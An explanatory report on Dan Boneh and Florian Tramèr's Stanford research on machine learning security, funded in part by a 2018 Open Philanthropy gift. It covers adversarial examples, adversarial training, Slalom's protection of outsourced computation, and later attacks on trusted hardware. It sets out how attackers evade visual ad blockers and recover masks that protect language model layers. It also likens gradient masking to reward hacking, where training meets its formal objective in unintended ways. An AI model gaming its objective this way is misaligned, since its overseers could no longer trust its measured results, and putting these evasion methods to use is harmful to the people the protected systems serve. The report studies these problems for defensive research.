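# Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr's machine learning security research at Stanford

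## The 2018 gift and the reasons for it

Machine learning security is the study of how learned models behave when someone tries to make them fail. Between 2017 and 2021, Dan Boneh, a cryptographer at Stanford University, and his PhD student Florian Tramèr wrote several papers in this field. The papers cover images that fool a classifier, training methods meant to resist such images, neural network computations on untrusted hardware, and the right way to test a defense. In July 2018, the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker with a program on risks from advanced AI, recommended a gift of $100,000 to Stanford to support the research. The grantmaker changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

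Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, investigated the gift. Good Ventures, which is Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation and Open Philanthropy's founding partner, lists the Stanford award under July 2018 and describes it as support for machine learning security research led by Boneh and Tramèr.

For the Boneh gift, Open Philanthropy published a few paragraphs of reasons, with no project, term or follow-up plan. A year earlier, Dewey had handled a much bigger Stanford grant, $1,337,600 over four years for the computer scientist Percy Liang, with robustness to adversarial attacks among its four candidate topics. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, the funder asked Liang for a research description, had two technical advisors review it, wrote down where it disagreed with him and planned to check in about every six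 months. The simpler process was sensible for a $100,000 gift, but it leaves little to judge the gift by except the published reasons.

Boneh headed Stanford's applied cryptography group and was known far more for cryptography than for machine learning. Tramèr had worked in both fields. In 2017 he published a formal model of secure processors with Rafael Pass and Elaine Shi, and in 2018 he was on a team that fooled object detectors by altering physical objects. He and Boneh had also worked with four co-authors on *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), a paper about making image classifiers harder to fool.

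### Adversarial examples

A neural network inside a web browser can look at each image on a page and decide whether it is an advertisement. To get an ad past it, an ad network can add a change δ to the ad's image, x, that is too small for a reader to notice but makes the neural network label x + δ as ordinary content. The altered image is called an adversarial example. In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) used this and related attacks against seven visual ad detectors and succeeded against all of them.

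How the ad network finds δ depends on what it knows. Ad blockers run on the user's machine, so anyone can download one and read the model's parameters. The ad network can use them to compute a gradient, which gives the direction to shift each pixel to lower the model's confidence that the image is an ad. In this white-box attack, it takes a small step in that direction, trims the change back to the permitted size, and repeats. An attacker who cannot see the parameters has to mount a black-box attack, often by building an adversarial example against its own model and hoping that the target misclassifies it too.

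A threat model sets out what the attacker knows, may change and wants. Here the ad network knows the parameters, may alter only its own ad, and wants to evade the blocker without the reader noticing. The perturbation budget is the permitted size of the change, which researchers usually state as a norm. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change every color value in the image by up to 4 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. An ℓ1 budget caps the sum of all the changes, so the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels.

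With a budget fixed, "worst case" has an exact meaning. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, write S for the set of permitted changes and define the adversarial error rate of a classifier f as

R(f; S) = E [ max over r in S of 1{ f(x + r) ≠ y } ]

where y is the correct label, the term 1{…} equals 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right, and E averages over images. Take out the maximum and the ordinary error rate is left. The two can be very far apart. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Tramèr and Boneh's undefended network labeled 95.7% of test images correctly. Under attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 it got none of them right.

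Adversarial training is the usual countermeasure. At each training step, an attack searches for the most damaging permitted version of each image, and the network learns to label that version correctly. This raised accuracy under the same attack to 71.0%.

### The funder's case

Open Philanthropy argued that security research tests how learned models perform in the worst case, and that this is a promising way to make sure models are "doing the right thing" in a way that generalizes. It therefore expected excellent work in the area to matter a great deal for AI safety. It considered Tramèr a very strong student who was already doing such work. It also expected more funding for safety-relevant areas to move the field in a good direction, and called this gift "a small nudge".

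Security research probes worst-case behavior almost by definition, because the formula contains a maximum. But the maximum covers only the changes that the researcher has decided to permit, and it is generally too hard to compute for a large network, so researchers run the best attack they have and report the damage. A successful attack proves that the model fails, but an attack may fail only because it was weak. Some defenses come with a mathematical guarantee, though Tramèr and Boneh note that the guaranteed robustness is well below what adversarial training appears to deliver.

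The argument depends mostly on the step from worst-case behavior to "doing the right thing", and there is a good case for that step. A model can score well on an ordinary test by relying on patterns that happen to accompany the right answer, and the test won't expose this because its images contain the same patterns. An attacker looking for failures will break those patterns on purpose. Tramèr and Boneh read adversarial examples this way, as a sign that models pick up "superficial and brittle data statistics", and cite *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) among the work behind that view. On this view, the network that fell from 95.7% to zero had never learned to recognize a cat in the way its test score suggested.

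It is much less clear whether fixing the failure produces a model that does the right thing in general. The CIFAR-10 network kept 71.0% accuracy against the ℓ∞ changes it was trained to resist, but only 16.4% when the attacker could also choose ℓ1 changes, which were not part of its training.

A skeptic can go further and doubt that this research bears on the problem Open Philanthropy cares about. The central worry about advanced AI is that a capable system will pursue something its designers did not intend. An image classifier hardly has aims, and learning that it still labels a picture "cat" after every pixel has changed slightly seems to reveal nothing about what a more capable system would try to do. Tramèr's later paper *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives the skeptic some support. It describes how defenses against small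 changes can make a model miss changes that alter what the picture shows, so a model can score better on robustness while agreeing less with a person's judgments.

Tramèr and his co-authors did answer a related complaint, that real attackers rarely have to limit themselves to invisible changes. They point out that ad networks trying to evade ad blockers do face this limit. An ad network has to get one particular ad past the blocker, cannot keep trying new ads until one gets through, and does not want the user to notice. This argument convincingly shows that the threat model fits at least one real security problem, but it does not resolve the question about aims.

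The better reply is that the procedure doesn't require images or small changes: decide what counts as a failure, search hard for inputs that cause it, train on those inputs, and search again. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later funded a project of this kind, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had proposed. For *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), contractors spent many months writing and labeling adversarial examples by hand. So people mainly concerned with advanced AI did find the method worth borrowing, roughly as Open Philanthropy had bet they would.

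The reply only partly answers the skeptic. The search needs a definition of failure, and "the model classified an ad as ordinary content" is far easier to specify than "the model has the wrong goal". A system might also behave well on every input anyone tries, for reasons that later stop holding. A weaker version of Open Philanthropy's premise probably still holds, in which finding a bad worst case is strong evidence that a model is not doing the right thing, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is.

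Open Philanthropy's judgment of Tramèr has held up best. By July 2018 he had published a paper on adversarial training in a well-regarded venue and, in June, released a first version of Slalom, a system for checking outsourced neural network computation and keeping it private. He later spent a year at Google Brain and then became a professor at ETH Zurich, where he leads a lab. But his strength counts against the last part of the case, because a student this good, with a well-known advisor and a Swiss fellowship, was likely to do excellent security research without the gift.

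$100,000 was a small sum with which to nudge a field, even in 2018. That October the US National Science Foundation put a hundred times as much into a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning at six universities, including Stanford, according to UC San Diego's *$10M grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2018). A small gift can still show students and faculty that a funder takes a topic seriously, and Open Philanthropy funded other work on this one. In 2018 it also paid toward a workshop on machine learning and computer security at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, through a discretionary grant to Stanford. Open Philanthropy lists that grant at $6,771 and Good Ventures lists it at $2,539, probably because Open Philanthropy updated its figure in June 2020. Dewey was also one of two investigators on a $150,000 grant from Open Philanthropy to the Berryville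 Institute of Machine Learning, for a taxonomy of known attacks and a risk analysis of machine learning systems. If these grants moved the field at all, they did so together, and no one can separate out the effect of Boneh's gift.

### What the money can have paid for

The gift could not have funded some of the best-known work, which came before it. Tramèr, Boneh and their co-authors posted *Ensemble Adversarial Training* in May 2017, fourteen months before the award, and in the paper they credit the US Army Research Laboratory and Army Research Office. The first version of Slalom appeared about a month before the award. The gift might have helped with later revisions of Slalom, but the idea and the first results already existed.

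The papers' acknowledgments are the best evidence for the period after July 2018, but that evidence is limited. Tramèr, Boneh and their co-authors first posted the ad-blocking paper in November 2018. In the version published a year later, they thank the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research, the Simons Foundation, Google, the Swiss National Science Foundation and the German research ministry, but not Open Philanthropy. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr credits only the Swiss foundation.

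In 2020, when Tramèr and three co-authors broke thirteen published defenses, he attributed his own funding to the Swiss foundation, a National Science Foundation award and a gift from the Open Philanthropy Project. He has also credited Open Philanthropy and the Swiss foundation with supporting part of his graduate studies.

The simplest explanation that fits all this is that the gift went largely toward supporting Tramèr himself. The Liang grant allows a rough comparison. It provided about $334,000 a year for about three graduate students and a fifth of Liang's research time, so each student cost at most about $111,000 a year. At that rate, Boneh's gift would have supported a student for most of a year, or longer if Liang's time took up much of the grant. Support for a student isn't tied to a single paper, which may be why the acknowledgments are so uneven. A gift toward a whole line of research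 can also free up other money, and no acknowledgment would show what the gift made possible in that way.

Open Philanthropy's later robustness grants were larger than the 2018 gift mainly because they ran for longer. It recommended $330,792 over three years to Stanford for early-career research by Dimitris Tsipras, and $343,235 over three years to Carnegie Mellon University for Aditi Raghunathan's research on adversarial examples. Longterm Wiki, an online database, dates the Carnegie Mellon grant to July 2022. The two grants come to about $110,000 and $114,000 a year, each slightly more than Boneh and Tramèr received in total.

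## Training models to resist adversarial examples

Adversarial training tries to push down the adversarial error rate directly. Because that rate only counts answers as right or wrong, it has no useful gradient, and training replaces it with a loss L, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The task is to find parameters θ for the network f that solve

min over θ of E [ max over r in S of L( f(x + r), y ) ]

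The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the trainer's.

In practice, an attack approximates the maximum, and running it at every training step takes a lot of computation. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) note in *Fast is better than free* that training on an attack of N steps typically takes N times as long as ordinary training. In 2017, researchers had not made multi-step training work on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, so they used single-step attacks instead.

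The standard one-step attack treats the loss as a straight slope around the image. If it really were one, the best ℓ∞ attack would be to check which direction raises the loss at each pixel and move the pixel that way by the whole budget ε:

r = ε · sign( gradient of L at x )

### Gradient masking

Training on this attack replaces the true maximum loss with the attack's estimate of it, and the network's parameters affect how accurate that estimate is. The training loss can therefore become low in two ways. The network can become robust, so that no permitted change to an image raises the loss much. Or the loss can become so sharply curved around each image that the gradient there is a poor guide. The attack then produces a weak change, and the network labels the changed image correctly, even though other permitted changes would still fool it. This second outcome is called gradient masking,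 and the training objective does not favor real robustness over it.

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Boneh and their co-authors compared gradient masking to reward hacking, in which an agent maximizes its formal objective through behavior its designer did not intend. They had evidence that adversarial training did more than make the network memorize one attack; it also made the attack produce weaker examples. An undefended network, Inception v4, mislabeled 39.2% of the one-step examples built on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 31.1% of those built on an adversarially trained copy. This may be the most relevant result in the body of work for a funder worried about systems that meet their formal objectives in unintended ways, although it predates the gift.

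Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio had trained the Inception v3 model in earlier work, and Kurakin and Goodfellow also co-wrote the ensemble paper. The three had found that the model resisted one-step attacks and concluded that it should resist black-box attacks too. With a perturbation budget of 16/256, it mislabeled 26.6% of one-step examples, not far above its 22.0% error on unaltered images.

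The new paper overturned that conclusion with a small change to the attack. The attacker first uses half of the allowed change to move every pixel up or down at random, then computes the gradient from the new position and uses the other half to follow it. The error rate rose to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps and no random start reached only 58.3%, so, close to the original image, the gradient was a worse guide than a random direction. The gradients there were larger on average than in the ordinary network, but they pointed the wrong way.

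Black-box attacks also revealed gradient masking. One-step examples built on Inception v4, with no knowledge of the defended network, fooled that network 36.3% of the time. An attacker who knows the parameters should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack suggests that gradients are masked. An automated test in *Auto-ART* (2026) caught 11 of 12 configurations known to mask gradients.

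### Ensemble adversarial training

The researchers addressed this by using a few other networks, already trained and kept fixed, to generate some of the adversarial examples. In every batch, they replaced half the images with one-step adversarial examples, choosing at random whether to generate them from the network in training or from a fixed one. Changes that fool one network often fool another, so examples from the fixed networks are reasonable approximations of the changes that would most increase the loss of the network in training. That network cannot learn to weaken these examples, because its parameters are not used to generate them.

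They tested the result with black-box attacks built on other networks that had played no part in training, and recorded the worst outcome. These are the error rates for Inception ResNet v2, a larger network than Inception v3:

| Training | Unaltered images | White-box, one step | Worst black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
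| Ensemble adversarial | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training cut the worst black-box error from 34.5% to 27.0% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.4 points. The gap between the two attack columns also nearly closed, as one would expect if there was less masking.

Using fixed networks mattered more than using a variety of them. When Tramèr, Boneh and their coauthors trained Inception v3 with three fixed networks instead of two, the worst black-box error fell only from 34.0% to 33.4%, while the white-box one-step error rose from 30.0% to 43.3%. They also proved a bound on the error that future black-box attackers could cause, but it holds only if those attackers are not much stronger on average than the ones used in training, which no one can know in advance.

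The method was tested publicly in a contest at NIPS 2017 (now NeurIPS). Entrants submitted black-box attacks or defenses, and each defense's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 submissions in the first development round, scoring 95.3% to the runner-up's 89.9%. The organizers had deliberately chosen easy images, and the network classified 97.9% of them correctly without any attack.

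The team then released the network, which let other entrants mount white-box attacks on it. Most of the top defenses in the final round were still built on it. The contest scored defenses by average accuracy, an odd choice for security because a real attacker would pick the attack that works. The final winner also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against some attacks. The entry with the best worst-case accuracy randomly altered each image before passing it to the released network, and it stayed above 53% against every attack submitted.

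Ensemble training did not solve the white-box problem. Its error rates were about the same as the earlier adversarially trained network's, both against multi-step attacks and against the one-step attack with a random start, where they were roughly 65%. Tramèr, Boneh and their co-authors argued that black-box security is a reasonable and more tractable goal for deployed models. That is fair for a model on a company's server, as long as nobody steals it, but it doesn't help an ad blocker that ships its model to every user.

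### One-step training since 2017

Tramèr and his co-authors had also tried training on their own random-start attack. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the resulting network correctly classified more than 90% of those examples but only 18.0% of examples from a 20-step attack. One-step training did not seem able to make models robust to white-box attacks.

Wong and colleagues revived one-step adversarial training in 2020 with a different random start. They drew each pixel's starting change uniformly from between −ε and ε, took one gradient step of 1.25ε, and clipped the total change to stay within ε. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, their model had 46.1% accuracy under a strong multi-step attack, compared with 0% for one-step training without a random start. They called their method as effective as multi-step training, which slightly overstates the result. Seven-step training with the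 same speed-ups reached 50.7%, though it took 69 minutes compared with 12 for their method.

The 2017 version moved each pixel by ε/2 in a random direction and then by ε/2 in a gradient step, so every pixel ended up either unchanged or changed by the full ε. Wong and colleagues suspected that it failed because the network also needed to train on the values in between. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports evidence against this explanation. Multi-step training that forced every pixel to move by the full ε reached 50.6% accuracy, compared with 50.5% for the standard method.

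The explanation offered there is that a random start makes the final change shorter on average, and a straight-line approximation is more accurate over a short distance. This is close to the 2017 diagnosis that one-step training failed because the straight-line approximation was poor. It also suggests that a random start should help less as the budget grows, and it does. At 16/255, one-step training with a random start reached 22.2%, while multi-step training reached 30.7%. Robust accuracy can also drop suddenly to zero partway through one-step training. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting, and it appears to be a return of the earlier failure.

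Robust image classification has improved a good deal since then, but defended models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% under a standard set of four attacks with a budget of 8/255. Ordinary classifiers had passed 99% on the same unaltered images by 2019. On ImageNet, the 30 defended models average 73.1% on unaltered images, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary model, and 46.7% under attack. Part of the gap on unaltered images exists because the defended models use weaker designs, but Bunzel still finds an average gap of 8.5 points when the designs match. The ImageNet budget on this leaderboard is 4/255, about a quarter of the one in the 2017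 experiments.

### Several kinds of change at once

Those scores apply to an attacker who keeps to one norm. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh studied whether a model could resist several kinds of change at once, starting with an artificial task in which a model cannot do so.

Suppose the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which is also +1 or −1 and usually equals the label. It also has 10,000 weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of 0.02 times the label. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 50.8% of the time. But when the label is +1, the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of the sum is right about 97.7% of the time. A classifier could sensibly rely on the strong feature or on the sum.

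An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 can lower every weak feature by 0.04, which moves their mean from 0.02 to −0.02 and the mean of their sum from 200 to −200. The same attacker can lower the strong feature only from 1 to 0.96. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2 can change the strong feature from 1 to −1, but spending that budget on the weak features would lower the mean of their sum only from 200 to 198. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the ℓ∞ attacker but not the ℓ1 attacker, and the reverse is true of a classifier that relies on the sum.

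Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can combine the two. Averaged over the two attackers, any classifier's error rate is at least 1/2, no better than always answering +1. After the ℓ∞ attacker shifts the weak features of inputs with label +1, their strong feature is usually +1 and their weak features center on −0.02. The same is true of inputs with label −1 after the ℓ1 attacker flips their strong feature. The two groups have exactly the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same argument works with the labels swapped.

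Photographs do not follow such simple distributions, and Tramèr and Boneh said that results about these distributions need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. So they measured the trade-off on real images. For each training image, they built both an ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 adversarial example and trained on whichever produced the higher loss. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only against ℓ∞ changes kept 71.0% accuracy against them, and one trained only against ℓ1 changes kept 66.2%. A single network that matched both could reach at most 66.2% against an attacker free to choose either kind of change, and theirs reached 61.1%.

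The five-point loss is noticeable but far smaller than the collapse in the theorem, and 61.1% is much better than the 16.4% accuracy of the network trained only on ℓ∞ changes against the same attacker. Attackers who could blend different kinds of change did more damage. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a network against both ℓ∞ changes and small rotations and shifts, its accuracy was 65.7% against an attacker who had to pick one kind and 56.0% against one who could blend them.

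Results on MNIST were much worse, though many researchers regarded it as nearly solved. A network trained against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 (Euclidean) changes kept only about 50% accuracy, partly because of gradient masking. Multi-step training was supposed to cure gradient masking, but here it caused some. Most MNIST pixels are black, with value 0, and the network learned to ignore any pixel below roughly the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. This works well against ℓ∞ changes, but an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold. Until a pixel crosses it, the gradient is zero, so gradient-based attacks can't detect that crossing would help. Attacks that use only the network's predictions exposed the weakness.

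Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, replied that the training method caused much of the trouble. Tramèr and Boneh had run a separate attack for each norm and compared the results at the end. Maini, Wong and Kolter instead ran a single attack that tries a step in each norm at every iteration and keeps the one that raises the loss most. With the same MNIST budgets, their method was easier to tune and reached 58.4% accuracy against all three kinds of change, compared with 42.1% for their best rerun of the older strategies.

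On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues reached 47.0% accuracy against all three kinds of changes, compared with 40.6% for the better of the older strategies. This is not directly comparable to Tramèr and Boneh's 61.1%, because Maini and colleagues also allowed ℓ2 changes and set larger budgets for the other two kinds. A fairer comparison is with their own network trained only on ℓ∞ changes, which kept 50.7% accuracy against those changes alone, less than four points higher. On MNIST, their result was still about eleven points below the 69.2% that results from separate networks suggest is possible.

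The reply shows that poor optimization caused part of the trade-off, but it doesn't establish how much is unavoidable. Most defended models are still designed mainly to resist attacks under one norm. *Auto-ART* reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points across norms for ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench.

### Where the threat is realistic

The ad-blocking study applied these ideas to a case where money is at stake. Tramèr and colleagues fooled seven visual detectors. Three were neural networks that examined individual frames of a web page, including one from Percival, an ad blocker built into the Chromium and Brave browsers. Changing each color value by at most 4/255 fooled all three every time. Another detector examined screenshots of whole pages. A single, nearly transparent overlay hid all the ads in the 20 test screenshots, none of which came from websites used to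 create the overlay.

The attacks could cause false detections as well as missed ads. In one demonstration, a Facebook user's doctored post made the detector mark another user's innocent post as an ad, so an ad blocker would hide it. The team also evaded a detector of radio ads with nearly inaudible noise.

Tramèr and his co-authors were pessimistic about defending ad blockers against adversarial examples, and the work on several norms helps explain why. Adversarial training assumes that the attacker makes only a particular kind of change, but an ad network can make any change that users won't notice. An ad blocker also has to decide in real time and avoid hiding ordinary content, while its opponents can take their time preparing attacks.

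In his doctoral thesis, *Measuring and enhancing the security of machine learning*, Tramèr (2021) argued that the security implications of adversarial examples had been overstated for many applications but were real for evading online content moderation. A burglar trying to get past a camera can wear a mask and doesn't need to change a few pixels invisibly. But someone posting a banned image needs people to see it clearly while the filter misses it, and an ad network is in the same position with its ads. Tramèr also concluded that existing defenses work only in "fundamentally limited threat models" and cannot stop realistic attacks.

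## Slalom and the protection of outsourced computation

The attacks described so far come through a model's input, but someone who controls the computer that runs the model doesn't need them. Suppose a hospital sends a scan to a cloud company, which runs a neural network on it and returns a diagnosis. The company could save money by running a cheaper network, and it could keep a copy of the scan. The hospital wants integrity, meaning that the answer is the agreed network's output for that scan, and privacy, meaning that the company learns nothing about the scan.

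In 2018, purely cryptographic methods existed for keeping outsourced computation private and for verifying its results, but they were slow. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) compared one of them, Gazelle, with a trusted execution environment (TEE). Gazelle took 3.5 seconds to classify one small CIFAR-10 image, while the TEE ran the same network on 450 images per second.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that runs code isolated from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. It also produces an attestation, a signed statement identifying the code it is running. A remote client can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key. A hospital, for example, can confirm that the right program is running before sending a scan over an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE.

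The simplest design runs the whole network inside the trusted execution environment (TEE), but this is slow. Neural networks run best on graphics processors (GPUs), and the TEEs of 2018 were in ordinary processors. Intel's version, SGX, had only 128 MB of protected memory. The weights of VGG16, a standard image classifier, take up about 550 MB, so the processor had to keep moving encrypted data in and out of that memory. Even MobileNet, a network small enough for phones, processed only 16 images per second in the TEE, compared with 900 on an unprotected GPU.

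Slalom divides a neural network's computation between a trusted execution environment (TEE) and a fast, untrusted GPU in the same machine. The GPU does the multiplications by weight matrices, which make up nearly all of the work. The TEE computes the simple nonlinear functions between them, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, which took about 1.5% of VGG16's computation. Because the GPU is untrusted, the TEE has to hide each input before sending it and check each result that comes back.

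### One layer, step by step

Both steps use whole numbers modulo a prime, so large values wrap around. Slalom uses the prime 2^24 − 3. It rounds a network's inputs and weights to whole numbers, which lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The prime 101 is big enough for an example.

For a layer with input x = (3, 5) and a weight matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (4, 3), the correct output is y = xW = (26, 18).

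Before any input arrives, the TEE picks a random mask r = (10, 20) and computes u = rW = (100, 70). When x arrives, the TEE sends the GPU x + r = (13, 25). The GPU multiplies this by W and gets (126, 88), which is (25, 88) modulo 101. Because (x + r)W = xW + rW, the TEE only has to subtract u to recover xW, which gives (−75, 18), or (26, 18) modulo 101. Nonlinear functions don't split this way, so the TEE computes them itself.

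Someone watching the GPU learns nothing about x from (13, 25), since every possible x would produce it under some mask. But the TEE can safely use each mask only once. If it used r again for the input (4, 9), the GPU would receive (14, 29), and an observer could subtract the two messages to find that the inputs differ by (1, 4).

To check the result, the TEE holds a secret vector s = (7, 2) and has computed Ws = (16, 34) in advance. If y is correct, y·s and x·Ws are equal, because both are xWs. Here both are 218, or 16 modulo 101. If the server cheats and the TEE gets y = (27, 18), y·s is 225, or 23 modulo 101, so the TEE rejects the result.

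Some wrong answers do pass, such as (28, 11), which also gives 218. But the server can find one only by luck as long as s stays secret. The check is a version of one that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. If the entries of s are chosen at random from a set of |S| values, any given wrong answer passes with probability at most 1/|S|. This is because, if the answer is wrong in one entry and all the other entries of s are fixed, at most one value of the corresponding entry of s makes the errors cancel. Repeating the check k times with fresh secrets lowers this bound to 1/|S|^k.

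Checking a result takes much less work than computing it. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications, while Freivalds' check takes 3n². If Ws is computed in advance, checking one input to a layer takes one multiplication for each input value and one for each output value. For a fully connected layer with 4,096 of each, that is 8,192 multiplications instead of about 16.8 million. The TEE also does not need to store W, which reduces the memory it needs for VGG16 from 550 MB to 36 MB, well within SGX's limit.

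Slalom runs the check twice on each layer and draws the entries of s from about a million values, so a wrong result for a layer has less than a 1 in 2^40 chance of passing. Over a 50-layer network, the server's chance of getting a wrong answer accepted is under 1 in 22 billion. Slalom can reuse s for many inputs, unlike the masks, because s never leaves the TEE. Using it n times raises the server's chance of cheating successfully by at most a factor of n.

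### How much faster it was

Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom on a desktop Intel processor with SGX and an Nvidia Titan XP GPU. They compared it with running the whole network in the TEE on a single thread. These are the speedups in images per second:

| Network | Integrity only | Integrity and privacy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3× | 10.7× |
| MobileNet, modified | 6.4× | 4.1× |
| ResNets, 18 to 152 layers | 6.6× to 14.4× | 4.4× to 9.0× |

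Tramèr and Boneh summarize the speedups as 6 to 20 times for integrity alone and 4 to 11 times with privacy added. These ranges leave out the standard MobileNet, which ran only 3.6 times faster with integrity. MobileNet does much less arithmetic per layer than VGG16, so the TEE saves less by checking a layer instead of computing it. The modified version removes some nonlinear functions so that the TEE can check two steps at once. The ResNet privacy figures come from a preliminary implementation that performed all the necessary operations but did not construct the values of u properly. The figures are fair estimates of speed, but that implementation could not have returned correct answers.

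The bigger reservation is that the privacy timings leave out preparation. They start when the input arrives, after the TEE has already computed u for every layer. That computation takes as much matrix multiplication as running the network once, and the TEE has to repeat it for every image. The TEE also has to store the results, about 13.6 million numbers per image for VGG16. Tramèr and Boneh say the approach suits a service whose data arrives irregularly, because the TEE can prepare during quiet periods. A server that is busy all day would gain very little from the private version. The integrity check does not have this problem, since the TEE computes Ws once and keeps it.

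Slalom was also much slower than an unprotected GPU. At 3.6 times the TEE's speed, the standard MobileNet would process about 58 images per second, compared with 900 on the GPU alone.

### GPUs with their own protection

Slalom reveals the model's weights to the server. This is acceptable when the server's owner also owns the model, but a client cannot use Slalom to run a secret model on someone else's machine. Slalom also does not cover training, which Tramèr and Boneh left as an open problem. The weights change after every batch of training data, so u and Ws go out of date immediately, and rounding everything to whole numbers is harder because the weights change so much in size during training.

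Newer hardware addresses both limits by extending the TEE to the GPU. On Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs, the processor and GPU encrypt the data that passes between them, and the GPU releases its keys only after attestation succeeds. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Protection reduced a language model's throughput by about 1% to 3% when the software was configured well, but by 30% to 40% otherwise. It reduced training throughput on all eight GPUs by 10% to 13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, and they didn't test security. Still, these slowdowns are far smaller than the one in 2018, which was a factor of more than 50. Anyone who can get this hardware, and trusts it, has little reason to split a network the way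 Slalom does.

### Attacks on the hardware

SGX has become harder to trust since 2018. Several attacks on it were already public that year, but Tramèr and Boneh expected that Intel could in time make it secure enough for Slalom. They also pointed out that many of those attacks work by watching which steps a program takes, and a neural network takes the same steps whatever its input, so the steps do not reveal the input. The more recent attacks do not depend on watching a program's steps.

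Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's memory module and its slot and records the encrypted traffic. Server TEEs from Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext. By matching repeated patterns, the team recovered the secret key used for Intel's attestations from a machine that Intel's checks rated fully up to date. With that key they could sign an attestation for a program running with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's GPU attestation by presenting an attestation from a different computer.

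De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, reduced the cost of parts for such a device to $159. Their device drops chosen writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. This let them give their own virtual machine the attested identity of a legitimate one on TDX, Intel's current server TEE. An attacker needs only one short visit to install the device and can do the rest in software. Some attacks, such as XCA's *Mior* (2026), need only software. *Mior* lets whoever runs the host machine read and change memory protected by SEV-SNP, AMD's server TEE.

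A break of this kind would defeat both Slalom's privacy and its integrity protections. An attacker who can read the TEE's memory can see the client's data and learn s, and with s can easily find false answers like (28, 11) that pass the check.

The desktop version of SGX that Slalom ran on was better protected against this class of physical attack than the server versions are. According to Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, its encryption varied with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. Chuang and colleagues describe the change as a way to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The smaller memory had made SGX slow for neural networks.

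The manufacturers do not plan to stop these attacks on existing chips. Intel (2025) considers them out of scope, and AMD (2025), in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, gave the same reason for not offering a fix. Nvidia's GPU protection builds on the assumptions of the processor TEEs it works with, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), and also excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Sakurai sees no realistic prospect of a hardware fix soon and proposes that clients verify which organization manages a machine. That check makes sense for a bank worried about hackers breaking into its cloud provider's software, but it is much less useful to a client who distrusts the provider itself, because the provider can open the server.

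### Attacks on reused masks

Other systems have used masks like Slalom's to protect a company's language model on a customer's device. Calculating a fresh u for every input takes a lot of computation, so designers may instead store a small set of masks, perhaps ten, along with their products, and mix them in random proportions each time. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, showed that this is unsafe because every mixture of the ten masks lies in the same ten-dimensional space. An attacker who submits an input of all zeros sees the mask alone, and after slightly more than ten such inputs can work out the whole space and filter out any later mask. In a simulation of one such design, modeled on TransLinkGuard, the attack recovered the secrets protecting one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in about six minutes.

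They also defeated the integrity check in a system called Soter, which hides test inputs with known answers among the real ones. Soter builds its tests from ten stored examples, so an attacker can learn to recognize the tests and return false results only for the other inputs.

Slalom avoids both problems because it uses each mask once and checks every result. But the shortcut others took saves a lot of time. When Saini and colleagues computed fresh masks on demand inside the TEE, the Llama model took 187 seconds to produce its first piece of text, compared with 3.6 seconds using stored masks. Slalom would compute the masks before the request arrived, but the TEE would still have to do that work.

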